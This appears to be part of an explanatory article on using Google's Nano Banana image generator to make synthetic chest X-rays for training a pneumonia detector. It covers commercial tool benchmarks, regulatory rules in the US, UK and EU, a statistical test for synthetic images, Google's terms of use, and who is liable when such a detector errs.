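*Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease, Pneumothorax, and Pleural Effusion* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested four commercial products on 2,040 consecutive adults who had a chest X-ray at one of four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Their median age was 72. Two chest radiologists labelled each X-ray with access to the patient's earlier and later scans, and a third decided when they disagreed. Airspace disease, the category closest to pneumonia, covers opacities caused by material filling the air sacs.

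| Measure for airspace disease | Range over the four products |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83–0.88 |
| Sensitivity, all cases | 72–91% |
| Sensitivity, faint cases | 33–61% |
| Specificity, X-rays with no more than one finding | 85–96% |
| Specificity, X-rays with four or more findings | 27–69% |

The classifier trained on Nano Banana's images scored 0.877 on the RSNA X-rays, which is similar to a commercial product's score, but on an easier test. It only had to separate opacities from normal lungs, while the products were tested on elderly patients who often had several things wrong at once. The last two rows of the table show how much that matters. In the patients with the most findings, the worst product wrongly flagged nearly three quarters of those without airspace disease. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for the Nano Banana classifier.

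### What regulators accept

In the 2025 study, Peng and colleagues write that synthetic data alone are "insufficient for FDA or CE marking", but they cite no source. The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which clears medical devices, and a CE mark is the declaration a device needs for sale in the European Union. The statement is right in practice about testing, because regulators ask for evidence from the intended patients. They have no general ban on synthetic images, so a company may train on them if it can prove on real images that the resulting detector works.

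In the United States, the regulation for software that flags urgent scans, 21 CFR 892.2080, requires test cases from important groups, including patients with associated diseases and images taken under different conditions, in large enough numbers to estimate performance for each group. A neighbouring regulation, for software that marks suspicious areas, also requires proof that doctors read the images better with the software than without it. A test made up of generated patients would probably not meet either requirement.

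In its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that contain AI, the FDA also asks companies to describe their development data. A company that trained on Nano Banana's X-rays could supply its prompts and its 300 images, but it couldn't say which patients' X-rays the generator had learned from, how old those patients were or who had diagnosed them. Good results on real patients might make up for that, but the company would have to persuade the FDA.

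Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that the FDA is also exploring AI-generated data for testing, as a way to shorten trials of new imaging devices from years to months. FDA researchers have made synthetic images themselves. In *T-SYNTH*, Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) used a physics simulation of the breast to produce paired two-dimensional mammograms and three-dimensional breast scans. Because the simulation places every structure, they know the correct label for each pixel. Nano Banana's images have no pixel labels, and their only label is the word in the prompt. T-SYNTH is research and doesn't commit the FDA to accepting simulated patients as evidence.

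Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), agreed ten principles of good machine learning practice with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021, and an international forum of device regulators issued an updated version in January 2025. Under the original principles, test data must represent the intended patients and be independent of the training data. Independence is hard to prove here because Google doesn't disclose what Nano Banana was trained on. One solution is to test on X-rays taken after Google released the generator, since it cannot have been trained on them. The MHRA also distributes synthetic patient records for research, but these are tables, not scans, and offering them to researchers doesn't mean the agency would accept them as proof that a device works.

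The EU's medical device regulation requires clinical evidence that a device performs as intended. The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for high-risk systems, which generally include diagnostic software that an outside body must assess. Article 10 of the Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Under the Act, developers should try synthetic data before they use sensitive personal data to look for bias, so using synthetic data is clearly not a problem in itself. But it would be difficult to defend 220 X-rays of adults as representative of a hospital's patients when nobody has reported checking their ages, sexes or diagnoses.

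The European position may be loosening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices. According to an opinion article in MedCity News (2026), the proposal acknowledged a role for "in-silico" evidence, meaning evidence from computer models, in showing that a device is safe and works. Because that term covers a simulated heart valve as well as a generated X-ray, the proposal is weak support for testing a pneumonia detector on synthetic patients.

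Hendricks-Sturrup and Emmott (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation*, write that regulators and payers around the world are still exploring how they could use synthetic data. Declerck (2026), who compared European projects on synthetic health data, lists clearer regulation, better evaluation and care over the original data among the conditions for moving beyond pilots. In their review, Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez call for rigorous external validation before such methods are used in clinical products.

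### A statistical test for synthetic images

Before synthetic images can replace patients in a trial, someone has to check that they resemble real ones. In November 2026, researchers from Virginia Tech, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, Texas Tech and Princeton published a tool for this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Healthcare in Europe, it combines statistics with computational topology, which describes images by the shapes in them. A program of this kind might gradually raise a brightness threshold and count the separate bright patches and enclosed dark holes at each level. Two sets of mammograms can have the same average brightness but differ in these counts, for instance because a generator draws the fine strands of breast tissue too smoothly.

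The team tried the tool on synthetic and real mammograms in a comparison involving different radiation doses. Yulia Gel, a statistician at Virginia Tech, says the aim is for trials with synthetic data to reach the same conclusions as trials with real people. The FDA's device centre helped fund the work, and the team is talking to the agency about adapting the tool to evaluate devices before and after they go on sale.

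The announcement says the tool "ensures" images are accurate enough for clinical trials, but a comparison of this kind can't ensure that. If a statistical test finds no difference between two sets of images, the sets may be alike, or the test may have used too few images or measured the wrong features. Even a close match in shape doesn't guarantee that a trial would reach the same conclusion with either set, and the announcement doesn't report how often the conclusions would differ.

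The generated X-rays may well differ from real ones. William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes an earlier test that found systematic gaps between synthetic and real medical images. The test's developers also designed a mathematical transformation that brings the synthetic images much closer to real scans.

Correct labels matter more for training a classifier than resemblance to real X-rays, and this kind of comparison doesn't check them. A set of generated X-rays could match real ones perfectly as a whole even if half of its "pneumonia" images showed healthy lungs. Comparing the pneumonia and healthy groups separately would be more informative, but this again requires real X-rays with reliable labels for both.

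### Google's terms of use

A company would also need the right to use the images. Peng and colleagues don't say which Google service they used. The visible watermark suggests the Gemini app, because images made through Google's developer interface carried only an invisible one. Google's general terms of service cover the app, and the May 2024 version prohibits using AI-generated content from its services to develop machine learning models. Read literally, that includes fine-tuning a pneumonia classifier on Nano Banana's X-rays. Google may not want to stop academic studies like this one, and it can give permission, but a company could hardly build a product on the hope that Google would allow it.

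In 2025, Google's terms for developers prohibited clinical use and any use that requires clearance from a regulator. A lawyer could argue that making training images is not clinical use, because Nano Banana would never be used on a patient. The clearance clause is harder to get around, because the detector trained on those images would need clearance. The terms also prohibited building models that compete with Google's own, but a pneumonia detector doesn't compete with a general-purpose model. Google changes its terms often, so anyone planning a product should check the current ones and ask for written permission.

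In the 2025 study, Peng and colleagues say that watermarks raise intellectual property questions but don't discuss them. Cropping the bottom of each X-ray removed the visible watermark, but the invisible one, SynthID, is probably still there because Google designed it to survive cropping and resizing. Google's generative AI policy forbids misrepresenting where content came from in order to deceive people, and Peng and colleagues disclosed in both papers that the images were synthetic. The practical danger is that someone could later share the cropped X-rays without that disclosure, and they could end up in a collection of real ones.

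### Who is liable when the detector is wrong

If a hospital used the detector, it missed a pneumonia and the patient died, the hospital or doctor would be liable in most US states, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes him describing a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for software that acts more independently. He sees a possible shift towards shared liability in Utah, where the company Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals and has bought malpractice insurance.

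Courts have had little opportunity to settle who is liable when such software harms a patient. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI, analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving software or AI. Most concerned faulty care-management software, doctors who relied on software for a decision, or software failures inside a medical device. Patients struggle to win ordinary product liability claims against developers because software is intangible and its workings are difficult to examine. Neural networks make this harder, because a missed pneumonia can't be traced to a particular line of code.

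Doctors object to carrying the risk of an AI tool's errors by default. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it and the tool was right, the patient suffers a delay and the doctor may face a lawsuit. Toro-Tobon concludes that keeping a clinician "in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't be relied on to protect patients. A pneumonia detector with many false alarms would put doctors in this position every day, with the risk of unnecessary antibiotics instead of an unnecessary biopsy.

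In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed a framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Its principle is that responsibility should lie with whoever can best understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which settle in a contract which side pays if a patient sues. Some doctors want to go further and have the law shield them from liability for AI mistakes, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

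Peng and colleagues argue in the 2025 study that malpractice law doesn't address AI trained on synthetic data. The law has no special rules for it, but the general ones still apply. A court would ask whether the doctor gave the care a competent colleague in the same specialty would have given. Synthetic training complicates the developer's liability. If Nano Banana drew pneumonia wrongly, the mistake began with Google, but Google sold a general-purpose image generator and never offered it as a source of medical data. The person who typed the prompt chose to use it that way and was in a better position to have a radiologist check the images. Under the AMA's principle, that person would then bear most of the responsibility. A hospital that built its own detector this way would be both the developer and the user, with no vendor to share the responsibility.

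*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes allowing the use of a clinical AI system only if a document names who is responsible for developing the model, testing it locally, monitoring it, reviewing incidents and switching it off. For this detector, the document would also need to name someone responsible for the generated images and their labels.

### Prototypes for people without data

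The method is attractive because almost anyone can start using it. Peng and colleagues claim less for it in their 2026 study than they did in 2025, writing that general-purpose generators could lower the barriers to early-stage development where labelled data are limited. A doctor in a small hospital might have an idea for a detector but no image archive and no engineers. With a few hundred generated images, that doctor could find out in days whether the idea is worth applying for real data, a process that can take months. Fine-tuning a network still takes some programming, though AI coding tools have made that much easier.

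Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) accept in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* that synthetic data address real shortages, but warn that overuse could spread biases and speed up the degradation of models. Models can degrade when they are trained on the output of earlier models, losing the rare cases first. A hospital that trains a detector on X-rays generated by Nano Banana, and then uses the detector's answers to label its next training set, could end up with a detector that recognises only typical cases.

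The number of real patients needed for testing also limits how far access can widen. The classifier learned from about 110 generated pneumonia images, but measuring its sensitivity to within three percentage points takes about 385 real patients with pneumonia, and more for each group that a regulator wants to see separately. A team without real X-rays can therefore build a detector but can't find out whether it is safe. Once the team has collected enough real X-rays for the test, collecting another 220 for training takes little extra work, and real training images gave higher scores in the 2026 study.

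For common diseases, a prototype can be tested on public collections, as Peng and colleagues did, and this is enough to decide whether to continue. But a prototype that seems to work might get used on patients anyway. European law lets hospitals make and use their own devices if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market can meet their patients' needs. A hospital would struggle to show this for pneumonia on chest X-rays, because several products are already on sale.
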